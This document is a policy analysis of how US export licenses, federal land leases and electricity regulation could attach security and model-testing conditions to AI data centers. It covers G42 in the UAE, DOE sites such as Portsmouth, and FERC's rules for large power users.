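G42 keeps its American chips under a set of controls on buildings, computers, staff and customers that it calls the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE). Semafor reports that G42 screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work at the data centers. The computing equipment is physically separate from the cooling systems and security cameras, to make it harder for someone who hacks a camera to reach the servers.

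The RTE also records activity throughout the data centers, so staff can watch for unusual changes in computing use, including signs that a customer is training a model large enough to raise national security concerns. This could help with safety as well as security, because officials can ask about a dangerous model only if they know someone is training it. But G42 has not said publicly how large a model would trigger an alert, whom it would tell, or whether it would stop the training.

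In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025) promised regular audits, third-party validation and active oversight by both governments. CSIS cites an earlier report that US Defense Department contractors tested the Microsoft-operated sites for weaknesses.

| | What G42 and officials describe | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Checks on customers, workers and visitors | The grounds for rejection, and how often G42 rejects anyone |
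| Monitoring | Activity logs and changes in computing use | Alert levels, and who receives the alerts |
| Inspection | Audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments | The auditors' names, the dates and the results |
| Standards | Controls based on NIST's | The full list, and any gaps that auditors found |

Almost all the public detail comes from G42 and the Emirati government, both of which want more chips. A G42 press release distributed by Medianet (2025) described the RTE as "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. The State Department was more cautious in April 2026, when it called the RTE "already operational" and linked continued access to chips to "demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The RTE could be operational without having passed an inspection.

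G42 has also proposed a "common operating picture" that would show American officials where its chips are and who is using them. It plans to confirm the chips' location and use cryptography to track the work they do. If it works, officials could check continuously for unauthorized users instead of waiting for a report or a visit. In April the State Department said G42 and its American partners were still exploring the idea, while the Emirati embassy describes a pilot. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, called the system voluntary. If so, G42 could abandon it without breaking any export rule, unless a license or private contract required it.

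### The July 2026 rule

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into country group A:5 but kept the license requirement for advanced chips such as the GB300, except for recipients on a published list. G42 is on the list, so it needs no license as long as every end user is listed too. An unlisted buyer, such as a private bank, must get a license or ask BIS to add it to the list. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon also heads, needs a license, but BIS has announced that it intends to review applications involving MGX favorably.

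The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on a request to join the list, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The VEU program required the Defense and Energy Departments to agree as well. An applicant's compliance record counts toward Strategic Trade Authorization, the broadest license exception, but the Federal Register text gives no separate test for companies that want only chips. The text does not mention the RTE or require those companies to match it.

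American companies on the list can use the broad exception, while G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 can receive only chips and related computing goods. G42 and Core42's approval also expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS issues a new notice. BIS says the two must become US companies by then or apply again to stay on the list, but it does not define a US company. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, but a company could also move its headquarters to the United States or reincorporate there without changing its owners.

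Ownership could affect security indirectly. According to Just Security, an American G42 would be easier for the US government to oversee. But new shareholders would not make the servers harder to break into, and G42 does not have to improve its controls to meet the deadline.

BIS expects the whole rule to cut license applications by about 50 a year and save $950 in paperwork. The rule is worth far more than that to G42, because the company's earlier licenses took months to negotiate and limited how many chips it could buy.

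### Did the security conditions fall away?

Just Security argues that G42 can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions that Commerce had imposed on earlier shipments. It also finds no sign that the UAE made new security commitments or distanced itself further from China or Russia in return.

Lawyers put more weight on the rule's limits. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses that BIS did not generally ease chip exports to the UAE, since unlisted buyers still need licenses. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) calls the rule "a meaningful liberalization" and says its restrictions depend on the recipient.

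These readings are mostly compatible, since the lawyers are right about the country as a whole and Just Security is largely right about G42. BIS imposed security conditions through licenses, so new shipments that don't need a license aren't subject to license conditions. The entries for G42 and Core42 list no audits, customer reports or security standards to replace them.

Companies on the list still need licenses for the uses and users restricted under part 744 of the export regulations, such as weapons programs and blacklisted organizations. An exporter that knows about a violation cannot go ahead with the sale. These rules do not require G42 to keep its guards, logs or inspectors.

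It is less clear whether Chinese companies can rent the chips. The list covers "end users", but BIS did not traditionally treat renting out computing power as an export, so a cloud customer might not count as an end user. Just Security warned in July that the limits on Chinese remote access had been in the licenses, so the rule had removed them. BIS's November rule on remote access appears to restore some of those limits, but only for rentals above its threshold.

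G42 may keep the RTE anyway, because it wants to stay on the list after April 2027 and because Microsoft and other partners may insist on the same controls. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary "inaccurate". *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports his view that the new status will improve security. Morgan Lewis expects the compliance systems Emirati companies have already built to shape what the government asks of others in the region.

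The 2025 license conditions, the agreement between Microsoft and G42, and the audit results would settle much of this, but none of them is public. The license conditions would show whether earlier duties still apply to chips that G42 already has. The audits would show whether G42 kept its promises when it needed a license for every purchase.

### Saudi Arabia

In November 2025, Humain received approval for the same number of chips as G42, but with fewer visible security measures. Chavez compared the Gulf projects in October 2025 and found no Saudi equivalent of the RTE or the Microsoft agreement. Amazon planned to run the cloud systems in one Saudi project, which would at least leave an American company in charge of daily operations. In another, Humain would own and operate the data centers, starting with 18,000 Nvidia chips.

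BIS left Saudi Arabia out of the July 2026 rule, so Humain still needs individual licenses, and BIS can attach conditions, including security terms, to its next purchase. Under the current list, BIS can no longer do this for G42, which has described its security in more detail than Humain has.

Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to request the treatment that the UAE received, and Morgan Lewis expects BIS to use the July rule as a template. Other governments would struggle to work out which security measures to copy, because the rule contains praise for Emirati export controls but no standard that another country could meet. The UAE faced similar uncertainty in 2024, when an Emirati official told the CSIS researchers that the government hesitated to cut more ties with China until Washington explained what would earn the UAE a better country group.

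### Security, investment and alliance

Washington's demands and reasons changed from one stage to the next.

| Purpose | What Washington sought or cited | How it affected access |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Screening, monitoring, inspections and fewer ties to China | A condition of the 2024 and 2025 licenses |
| Investment | Emirati money for American projects | Reportedly delayed approvals in 2025 |
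| Alliance | Military cooperation and help against Iran | A main stated reason for the July 2026 rule |
| Ownership | G42 and Core42 becoming US companies | Needed by April 6, 2027 to avoid reapplying |

BIS also gave a security reason for the July rule, describing the UAE as a regional leader in export controls and noting that a US export control officer works there with local authorities to catch smugglers. But it first cited the two countries' cooperation against Iran and its allies, and it also pointed to more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also links the decision to the UAE's growing role in Washington's Iran strategy and to new revenue for American companies.

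Critics see a conflict of interest. Before the November 2025 approvals, Sheikh Tahnoon bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. MGX also invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using USD1, a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, which has ties to the Trump family. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July rule and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it.

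The timing does not prove that these transactions influenced the decisions, and the war with Iran gave the administration a separate reason to reward the UAE. The treatment of MGX is harder to explain from the public record, because BIS gave diplomatic, commercial and security reasons for upgrading the UAE but none for singling out MGX for favorable review.

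## Federal land for AI data centers and its lease terms

A company that builds a data center in the United States needs no export license for its chips, but it needs a lease if it builds on federal land, and the government can write conditions into that lease. President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, Executive Order 14141, was the fullest attempt to use such leases to influence how developers protect and test their models. President Trump revoked it six months later, before the Energy Department had asked for any proposals, and there is no sign that any company signed a lease on its terms.

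### From choosing a site to signing a lease

The order set a tight schedule. The Defense and Energy Departments had until the end of February 2025 to identify sites, and then had to determine whether they could legally lease each one. By March 31 they were to open a competition that would close within 30 days. They were to announce the winners and finish a framework for the leases by June 30. Winners would aim to start building by January 1, 2026, and to run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

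Applicants would describe their financing, construction plans, intended frontier training and proposed security measures. According to the order's text in the Federal Register, officials would then consider at least 16 criteria. One was the quality of the applicant's safety and security measures. Others included energy efficiency, labor standards, construction experience and whether the applicant already had another federal site. The order did not rank the criteria, so a company with mediocre security could have won because of its financing and energy plan.

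Tenants would pay fair market value for the land and cover the cost of environmental reviews, new power, transmission and eventual demolition. The government mainly offered speed, including staff dedicated to these projects and a goal of issuing every construction permit by the end of 2025. The value of the offer therefore depended on the agencies' ability to keep to that schedule.

### Security, testing, investors and government access

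Four of the order's ten lease terms concerned the models at a site or the people who could influence them.

The order's first lease term required tenants to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, to protect everything that companies developed, used or stored at the site, including model weights. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would select the standards from existing ones, and the institute would also write new security guidelines for frontier training. The Defense Department had a year to issue stricter rules for protecting computing hardware on its sites, with penalties for violations. The Energy Department would impose the same requirements on its own land as far as the law allowed. President Trump revoked the order almost six months before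 the Defense Department's rules were due.

Data center owners and operators would also have to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, meant to make it easier for the institute to study and evaluate models at the site for national-security and other significant risks. This came closer to a real safety condition than anything published for the validated end-user program or the Gulf deals, because officials could have learned what a model could do as well as who had access to it. But the order set no minimum standard for models to meet and did not require developers to fix problems or delay releases. It also left open whether the institute would get access to a model before its public release.

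The memorandum was to cover any model that a company developed, acquired, modified, ran or stored at the site. A model trained on private land in Texas, for example, would have come under the agreement if the developer served it to customers from a federal campus. A single federal campus could therefore have opened a developer's main products to evaluation, wherever the developer had trained them. The developer could still have excluded a particularly sensitive model by keeping it off the site.

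The order applied these terms to companies that contracted with the Defense or Energy Department, but it let one company own a data center that others used. As in the validated end-user program, the owner could have signed without any right to hand over its customer's model, unless its rental contract included the same duty.

The investor term required tenants to report who was financing the site and the models running there. The Defense or Energy Secretary could make them limit any investor's role on national security grounds. Finally, tenants would have to help the government regularly assess their models' implications for national security and give it access to the models for national security work at no more than market rates. That access would have made the government a customer, which is useful to the military but does not make a model safer.

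All these terms were required only to the extent that the Secretaries judged them lawful and consistent with national defense, national security or the public interest. A Secretary who disliked the testing agreement might therefore have dropped it without a new order from the president.

### Clean power and other aims

Most of the remaining terms had little to do with security or safety. Before a data center opened, the companies behind it had to buy enough new clean power to match its use hour by hour. Tenants had to explore geothermal energy and similar technologies, and plan to offer spare computing power to startups and small firms. They had to use a suitable share of advanced chips made in the United States, or plan how to start using them. Labor standards were a criterion in the competition.

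These aims could have weakened the safety purpose by using up what developers were willing to spend. In the earlier example of a one-gigawatt campus, the developer would accept up to $6 billion in costs to get power a year early, and each month of delay cost it $500 million. If arranging clean power took seven months longer than building a gas plant, the clean-power requirement would cost $3.5 billion, leaving $2.5 billion, enough for a $2 billion security program. A nine-month delay would leave only $1.5 billion, which would not cover the security program, and the developer would turn down the whole package.

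The clean power term was probably the greatest threat to the other lease terms, because it would have cost much more than an agreement to let officials test models. The chip requirement was plain industrial policy. But some of the other terms addressed neighbors' and voters' worries that data centers will raise their electricity bills, and a program that ignored those worries might not have lasted long enough for officials to test any models. The Trump administration kept that part of Biden's approach and dropped most of the rest.

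### What Executive Order 14318 offers

President Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025, through Executive Order 14318, which appears in the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The new order describes its aim as building AI infrastructure quickly by easing federal regulation. A project qualifies for help if it meets any one of four tests:

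- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand
- it protects national security
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it

The order defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI, so any such project should also pass the second test. The $500 million test matters more for suppliers, such as power plants, pipelines and chip factories.

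Qualifying projects can receive loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy their output. Officials are to shorten environmental reviews, publish permit schedules and simplify air and water permits. The order also creates a presumption that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not give an agency enough control to require an environmental review. A $900 million loan to a $2 billion campus would cover 45% of the cost, so the loan alone would not normally lead to a review.

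None of this help depends on how a company protects or tests its models. Biden's order singled out data centers that could train frontier models, while data centers qualify under the new order mainly by size and spending. The new order treats a campus that trains the world's most capable model the same as one of equal size that generates advertising images.

The new order also weakened the government's ability to use federal land as leverage over developers. Much of the order's help with permits extends to private land, which makes building there a better alternative.

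### The Energy Department's sites

The Energy Department listed 16 possible sites in its April 2025 *AI Infrastructure on DOE Lands Request for Information*. It chose four of them in July and asked for proposals that autumn. In March 2026 it announced a fifth project, at Portsmouth, Ohio.

| Site | Federal land | Developer | Planned data center | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | Up to 100,000 acres offered | None publicly known | No minimum size | Applications closed in November 2025 |
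| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 245 acres offered in two tracts | None | None | Department turned down all proposals |
| Paducah, Kentucky | About 785 acres offered | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1.8 GW | Developers chosen by July 2026 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 250 to 450 acres expected | Amentum | 1 GW | Lease talks announced in July 2026 |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | About 189 acres leased | SB Energy | 10 GW, including private land | First part of a phased lease signed |

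The Department of Energy offered tenants little besides land. In Idaho it would not supply electricity, water rights or a fiber connection, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* notes that companies would lease the land "as is, where is" and arrange their own grid connections. The department asked for plans covering at least ten years of operation. According to McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) in *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*, it expected projects to be viable without direct government funding, though applicants could discuss providing the department with computing power.

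The plan for Paducah is firmer. NextEra is to build 2 gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage, more than the campus needs, so that it can send the surplus to the grid. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives 2031 as the completion date. Tamborrino's *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (2026) gives 2032 and puts the computing capacity at about 1.2 gigawatts. According to Pounds, the department was still working to complete the Paducah lease in August.

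Amentum plans to use gas power at Savannah River first and advanced nuclear power later, World Nuclear News reports. Amentum's selection is not a final lease award. Any lease will depend on "safety and security evaluations", according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project*. The site still handles nuclear materials, so these evaluations may focus more on radiation and intruders than on AI models.

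Dropping Biden's conditions has not made federal land quick to use. At Paducah, the department took about nine months from requesting offers to announcing its partners, and construction will take roughly another five years. Biden's schedule of three months from opening a competition to announcing the winners now looks unrealistic, with or without security and testing terms.

### OpenAI and the land at Portsmouth

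Portsmouth is the most important case because a frontier developer will use the campus. In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts from SB Energy for 20 years. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centers, and the first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028.

In return for the government's help, SB Energy promised to build new power plants, pay for $4.2 billion in transmission lines and fund faster cleanup of the former uranium plant, according to the Department of Energy (2026). It also promised $40 million for nearby communities, and the project will cut its electricity use or supply backup power in emergencies. The department ties the cleanup to the land agreement, but it is unclear which of the other promises the lease makes enforceable. Many of them follow the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Tamborrino describes as nonbinding.

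These commitments show that the landlord of a rich AI developer will accept expensive terms to get a large project approved. Officials used that leverage to protect electricity customers and clean up the site. OpenAI has also made public commitments, including an annual report on local hiring, water, energy and community spending (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). None of the published commitments from either company covers protecting model weights or testing models.

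Even strict terms in a federal lease might not have applied to most of OpenAI's computing. The Department of Energy's *Environmental Site Assessment (ESA) of Batch 1 Leased Property* (2026) reports that the first part of the lease covers about 189 acres. SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center*, a request for help with federal permits, places the 10-gigawatt complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the federal site. If those figures describe the whole campus, the government owns less than 7% of the land. Forster reports that it is unclear whether any of OpenAI's data centers will be on federal land, at least initially.

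Excluding Portsmouth also lowers the earlier estimate of federal sites' share of data center capacity planned nationwide from about 4% to closer to 1%. A company that can buy adjacent land can often avoid conditions that apply only on federal land, unless officials attach them to permits or other help for the whole project.

### The 2025 terms and what followed

| Term in Biden's order | Announced for Energy Department sites by late 2026 |
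|---|---|
| Security standards covering model weights | None, apart from the unspecified evaluations at Savannah River |
| Agreement to let the AI Safety Institute evaluate models | None |
| Investor reporting and limits | None |
| Model access for national security | None, though Idaho applicants could offer computing power |
| New clean power, matched hourly | New power required, but mostly from gas |
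| Tenants pay for the infrastructure they need | Largely kept |
| Computing power for small firms | None |
| US-made chips | None |

Public announcements leave out many contract details, so the leases could contain security terms that neither side has mentioned. They are unlikely to include a major testing program, though, since the department has publicized smaller commitments, such as community grants.

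The investor term in Biden's order might have led officials to scrutinize Portsmouth more closely. SB Energy has a Japanese owner, and Japan is funding $33.3 billion of gas generation for the project. The order would not have automatically barred the owner or the funding, and officials would have had little reason to reject money from an ally, but they could have asked who else was investing.

Executive Order 14318 directs the Defense Secretary to lease land on military bases competitively to qualifying projects that support the department's energy, workforce and mission needs. The Army has offered land on nine bases. The order makes these leases subject to "security and force protection considerations". Force protection means keeping troops and bases safe, so a base commander could exclude a suspicious contractor without having any control over how the tenant stores its model weights. The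 hardware rules that Biden ordered would have partly addressed this.

### What an agency may require of a tenant

Federal leasing laws give agencies a lot of freedom over terms. The Energy Department relies on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 for its general power to lease property. At Paducah it can also use the Hall Amendment, a 1993 law. Perkins Coie explains that this law covers property the department does not need at facilities that are closing or changing their purpose. It lets the Energy Secretary set terms that promote national security or the public interest, and charge less than market rent. These leases normally run for up to ten years, though the Secretary can include an option to renew for longer.

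Military leases come under section 2667 of Title 10 of the US Code, which similarly requires that the terms promote national defense or be in the public interest. These leases normally last no more than five years, and the government can revoke them at any time, unless the Secretary in charge finds that different terms would better serve either purpose. Investors in a multibillion-dollar campus will insist on such a finding. The Interior Department leases land and grants rights of way mainly under the Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976.

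None of these laws mentions AI models, but national security easily covers protecting weights from foreign spies and testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. A requirement to test for political bias or bad medical advice would have to rest on the vaguer public interest standard. A future president could restore the 2025 terms in new leases without Congress. Changing a signed lease would usually require the tenant's agreement, and by then the tenant may have spent billions on the site.

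The Constitution also limits what the government can ask for in return for a benefit. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The court held that the government could decide what its own program paid for, but could not use the money to control what the groups said outside the program. The case concerned grants and speech, and it is uncertain how judges would apply it to a data center lease.

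Officials could probably defend a lease term requiring tests of the models run at a federal site more easily than one requiring the tenant to publicly endorse a safety coalition's principles. A duty to test all of a company's models, wherever they run, would fall between the two. It would also improve safety much more than a site-only duty, because a developer could not escape it by moving a model to private land.

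## Electricity supply as a place to attach conditions

A data center on private land can avoid federal lease terms, but unless it generates all its own power, it still needs a utility. Public bodies can therefore set terms at several points between a developer's first request for power and the day it starts running its chips. They have done so often since 2025, mainly to protect other customers from higher bills and keep the grid stable.

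### From the request to the first megawatt

A developer that wants 300 megawatts for a data center near Columbus, Ohio, starts with the local utility, AEP Ohio. The utility then usually requests service from the high-voltage grid on the data center's behalf, according to RMI, an energy research organization. The company that owns the lines studies the request together with PJM, which runs the grid in Ohio and all or part of 12 other states.

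| Stage | Who decides | What the answer can be |
|---|---|---|
| First request | Local utility | Usually yes or later, with deposits |
| Grid study | Line owner and regional grid operator | Yes, or later if the grid needs new equipment |
| Rates and contract terms | State commission | Yes, no, or yes with conditions |
| Site, new power lines and plants | State and local bodies | Yes or no |
| Rules for grid studies and transmission service | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Yes or no to the rules, not to the customer |
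| Operation | Utility and grid operator | Orders to cut use in an emergency |

A utility with a monopoly generally has to serve the customers in its area, so it is more likely to delay a data center than to refuse it. AEP Ohio stopped signing new data center agreements in central Ohio in March 2023 because its lines were running short of capacity. The pause lasted until state regulators approved new terms in July 2025. Developers sometimes suspect motives other than capacity, and *Microsoft, PowerHouse Hillwood dispute data center service agreements* (Howland, 2026) reports that one has accused the Illinois utility ComEd of using its monopoly power to block a project.

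PJM has less power to refuse large users. Its independent market monitor filed a complaint asking FERC to establish that PJM could reject them, and FERC denied it, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*.

FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM, asserts exclusive authority over how grid companies study requests for interstate transmission service, but FERC does not rule on individual data centers. Under the order, states keep control over the terms of retail sales, who may make those sales, and the siting and construction of data centers. Most of Texas has its own grid, largely outside FERC's authority, so state officials there control nearly the whole process.

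### Federal rules for large users

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright proposed that FERC standardize how users of more than 20 megawatts connect to the interstate grid. FERC must consider such a proposal but can reject it, as it did in 2018 with an earlier secretary's plan to support coal and nuclear plants. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that FERC did not claim the broad authority Wright had proposed. Instead, on June 18, 2026, it ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their rules for large users or propose better ones.

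FERC listed five subjects for reform: faster studies, fair sharing of transmission costs, data centers beside power plants, services for users that can cut their demand, and power plants built near large users. The order to PJM suggests defining a large user as a new commercial or industrial site with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, connected at more than 69 kilovolts and not sharing a connection with a power plant. That definition would cover a steel mill as well as a data center training a frontier model. The order also suggests that grid companies complete their studies within 60 to 90 days.

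FERC already lets grid operators offer faster connections to customers that change their conduct. In December 2025 it told PJM to create new services for data centers located beside power plants. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that a data center can connect sooner if it accepts interruptions while the grid company finishes the upgrades needed for full service. A safety condition would also offer developers a faster connection, but in return for safety practices that the grid does not need.

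PJM then filed a plan with a tougher condition in August 2026. From June 2027, new users of 50 megawatts or more that did not bring their own new generating capacity would have been the first to lose power in a shortage. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9. *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026) quotes FERC's objection that PJM would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed", which is a matter for the states. FERC also found that the plan might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). It accepted the 50-megawatt definition and a registry of large users. The registry could help officials locate the biggest data centers, but it would not show which AI models are trained there.

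The grid operators filed new proposals on November 16. PJM wants to study large users and new power plants together in a one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible demand, users that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). The proposals still need FERC's approval.

### State laws, special rates and company pledges

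Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in June 2025, covers new electricity users of 75 megawatts or more, and regulators can lower that threshold. Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study, show that they control the site, and disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state. The disclosure helps utilities avoid planning several connections for a data center that the developer will build only once. Large users that connect after 2025 must also have equipment that lets the utility cut them off before the grid operator resorts to wider blackouts.

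Other states rely more on special rates, which make data centers pay for equipment they requested even if they do not use it. Under the Ohio terms, a data center larger than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the power it requested, for up to 12 years. If the 300-megawatt site near Columbus drew only 150 megawatts, it would still pay as if it were drawing 255. AEP Ohio reported that data center requests fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13 gigawatts once the new terms applied. Many of the abandoned requests were probably speculative, so a condition can help the grid partly by deterring weak projects.

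| Measure | Applies to | Main condition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERC's June 2026 orders | Grid operators; 50 MW suggested for PJM's large users | Clearer studies, costs and flexible services | Proposals filed, approval pending |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | Users of 75 MW or more | Fees, disclosure and emergency cuts | Law since June 2025 |
| AEP Ohio data center rate | New data centers above 25 MW | Payment for 85% of requested power | Approved in July 2025 |
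| Dominion Energy rate in Virginia | Users of 25 MW or more | 14-year contracts with minimum payments | Approved in November 2025, starts in January 2027 |
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Companies that signed | Paying for new power and grid upgrades | Nonbinding |

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House pledge in March 2026. They promised to supply or buy the new power generation they need and to pay for the grid upgrades it requires, so that households would not have to. Anthropic had made a similar promise in February. The Energy Department has pushed for better enforcement of this principle. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the department told FERC in October that PJM should track whether each project opens, shrinks or disappears, so that the right customers pay for new power plants.

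Paying more for power is a fairly light burden for a frontier developer. PJM plans a special purchase of new generating capacity at an average price of at most $555 per megawatt-day, though FERC has yet to decide who will pay. A one-gigawatt campus that had to buy 1,000 megawatts at that price would pay about $203 million a year. The campus in the earlier example would lose $500 million from a one-month delay, so its owner would have good reason to accept the charge if it brought power sooner.

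None of these measures requires a developer to protect its model weights or test its models. FERC cited national security in its June orders, but as a reason to connect data centers faster. Mandatory federal cybersecurity standards protect the equipment that runs the high-voltage grid, and Texas requires companies that register with its grid operator to certify that they obey limits on Chinese, Iranian, North Korean and Russian access to critical infrastructure. A data center could comply with both and still poorly protect the model weights it holds.

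### Power that Washington sells or finances

The federal government has more freedom to set conditions when it sells the electricity itself. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, supplies power to most of Tennessee and parts of six neighboring states, mainly through local utilities. The president nominates its board, which sets its rates without FERC's approval. The law that created TVA makes sales to industry secondary to serving households and farms, so the board has a legal basis for treating data centers differently from homes.

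TVA's board must approve requests above 100 megawatts, and in November 2024 it approved 150 megawatts for xAI's first Memphis site, with xAI agreeing to reduce its use when demand peaks. A federal body has therefore already used its direct say over a frontier developer's power supply to obtain a reliability condition. But xAI was already running its first chips there with the help of mobile gas generators, so a refusal might have made its expansion slower or more expensive without stopping it.

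Four other federal agencies, including the Bonneville Power Administration in the Northwest, sell power mostly from government dams. They can sell little of it directly to frontier developers because the law gives public bodies and cooperatives first claim. A data center can still benefit from this power by buying from a public or cooperative utility. Congress limited this in the Northwest in 1980 by making utilities pay a separate, usually higher rate for power to serve any new facility that adds 10 average megawatts or more of demand within a year. Congress could also set special terms for power that reaches frontier data centers. Bonneville also owns much of the region's transmission network and, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Moves to Speed Interconnection of Data Centers and Other Large Loads*, may copy the grid operators' new procedures.

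Energy Department loans usually support a utility's whole system, as with the $26.5 billion for Georgia and Alabama, but some are tied more closely to one AI company. In November 2025 the department lent Constellation Energy $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had signed a contract 14 months earlier to buy the plant's output for 20 years. The department could have asked Constellation to require security measures from Microsoft, but Constellation would then have had to reopen a contract it needed.

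### Why safety conditions fit electricity law badly

The Federal Power Act forbids utilities from giving any customer an undue preference, and state laws generally contain similar rules. Utilities can treat customers differently when those customers differ in ways that matter to electric service. For example, a data center that can shut down for an hour puts less strain on the grid than one that cannot, which may justify a cheaper or faster connection. But two data centers that draw the same power in the same way place the same burden on the grid, no matter how thoroughly each company tests its models.

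FERC also has no general mandate to make the companies it deals with behave better. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), civil rights groups wanted FERC's predecessor to forbid employment discrimination by the utilities it regulated. The Supreme Court held that the agency's duty to serve the public interest was not a license to promote the general public welfare. The agency could act on discrimination only to the extent that it affected matters such as the costs utilities passed on to customers. AI safety is further from FERC's work than utilities' employment practices are, because an AI developer is the utility's customer, not the company FERC regulates.

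PJM's failed plan suggests that a safety condition would be hard to impose at the regional level. The plan addressed a power shortage, which is PJM's core concern, and FERC still objected, citing state authority and possible discrimination. State commissions have the authority over retail electricity service that FERC lacks, but their staff mostly specialize in rates, power plants and engineering, and would struggle to judge whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. A state legislature could give its commission the mandate and pay for the expertise, but developers could then build in another state.

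### Faster power for certified sites

Lack of expertise is the easiest of these problems to solve. A specialist body such as CAISI could certify a site or developer, and the utility would only have to check the certificate. Congress could provide the mandate by amending the Federal Power Act so that preferring certified sites no longer counted as undue preference.

A faster queue has some precedent. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PJM’s Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026) describes a process that lets PJM consider up to ten large power plant projects each year ahead of the normal schedule. FERC accepted it because the plants could quickly ease a shortage. A faster queue for certified data centers would lack that justification under current law, since certification adds no power to the grid.

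The benefit of priority would also depend on which queue it shortened. Cutting a grid study from 90 days to 30 could be worth about $1 billion to the campus in the earlier example, but only if the study was what held up the project. A developer that must wait years for a new line would gain almost nothing from a faster study, but much more from first claim on the line's capacity. If the line could supply two large campuses and five wanted to use it, two certified developers could connect years before the others. The other three would have a strong incentive both to get certified and to sue.

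A narrower security condition might need no new law. In July 2024, about 60 data centers in northern Virginia disconnected from the grid almost at once after a fault on a power line, removing some 1,500 megawatts of demand. The grid stayed up, but operators had to act quickly to steady it. Hackers who controlled several large data center campuses could cause such a swing on purpose. Federal reliability law covers both users and owners of the high-voltage grid, including in Texas, so FERC could plausibly approve cybersecurity standards for the systems that control a large data center's power use. Some of these measures, such as screening staff and restricting remote access, would also make model weights harder to steal. But the standards would have to be about preventing blackouts, so there is no obvious way for them to require model testing.

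Federal power contracts are the better option for testing. TVA could offer earlier service to a developer that signed an evaluation agreement with CAISI, a condition similar to xAI's agreement to reduce its demand at peak times. TVA's board would have to defend the condition as consistent with TVA's purposes, and a local utility would often have to include it in its own contract with the data center. The offer would matter only to companies that wanted to build in TVA's region and could not get power as quickly elsewhere.

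### China's discounts for domestic chips

China has reportedly used electricity subsidies to encourage AI companies to use Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had increased subsidies that cut some large data centers' power bills by up to half. Data centers using foreign chips did not qualify. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had complained about the cost of running less efficient Chinese chips after regulators discouraged them from buying Nvidia's. The newspaper cited people familiar with the policy, and the full terms are not public.

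Chinese chips reportedly used 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to produce the same output. If they used 40% more, a data center that received the full 50% discount would pay 30% less for electricity than it would to do the same work on H20s at full price (1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7). A discount of about 29% would have been enough to cancel the extra cost. The larger discount could also help pay for new software and for engineers to adapt models to the Chinese chips.

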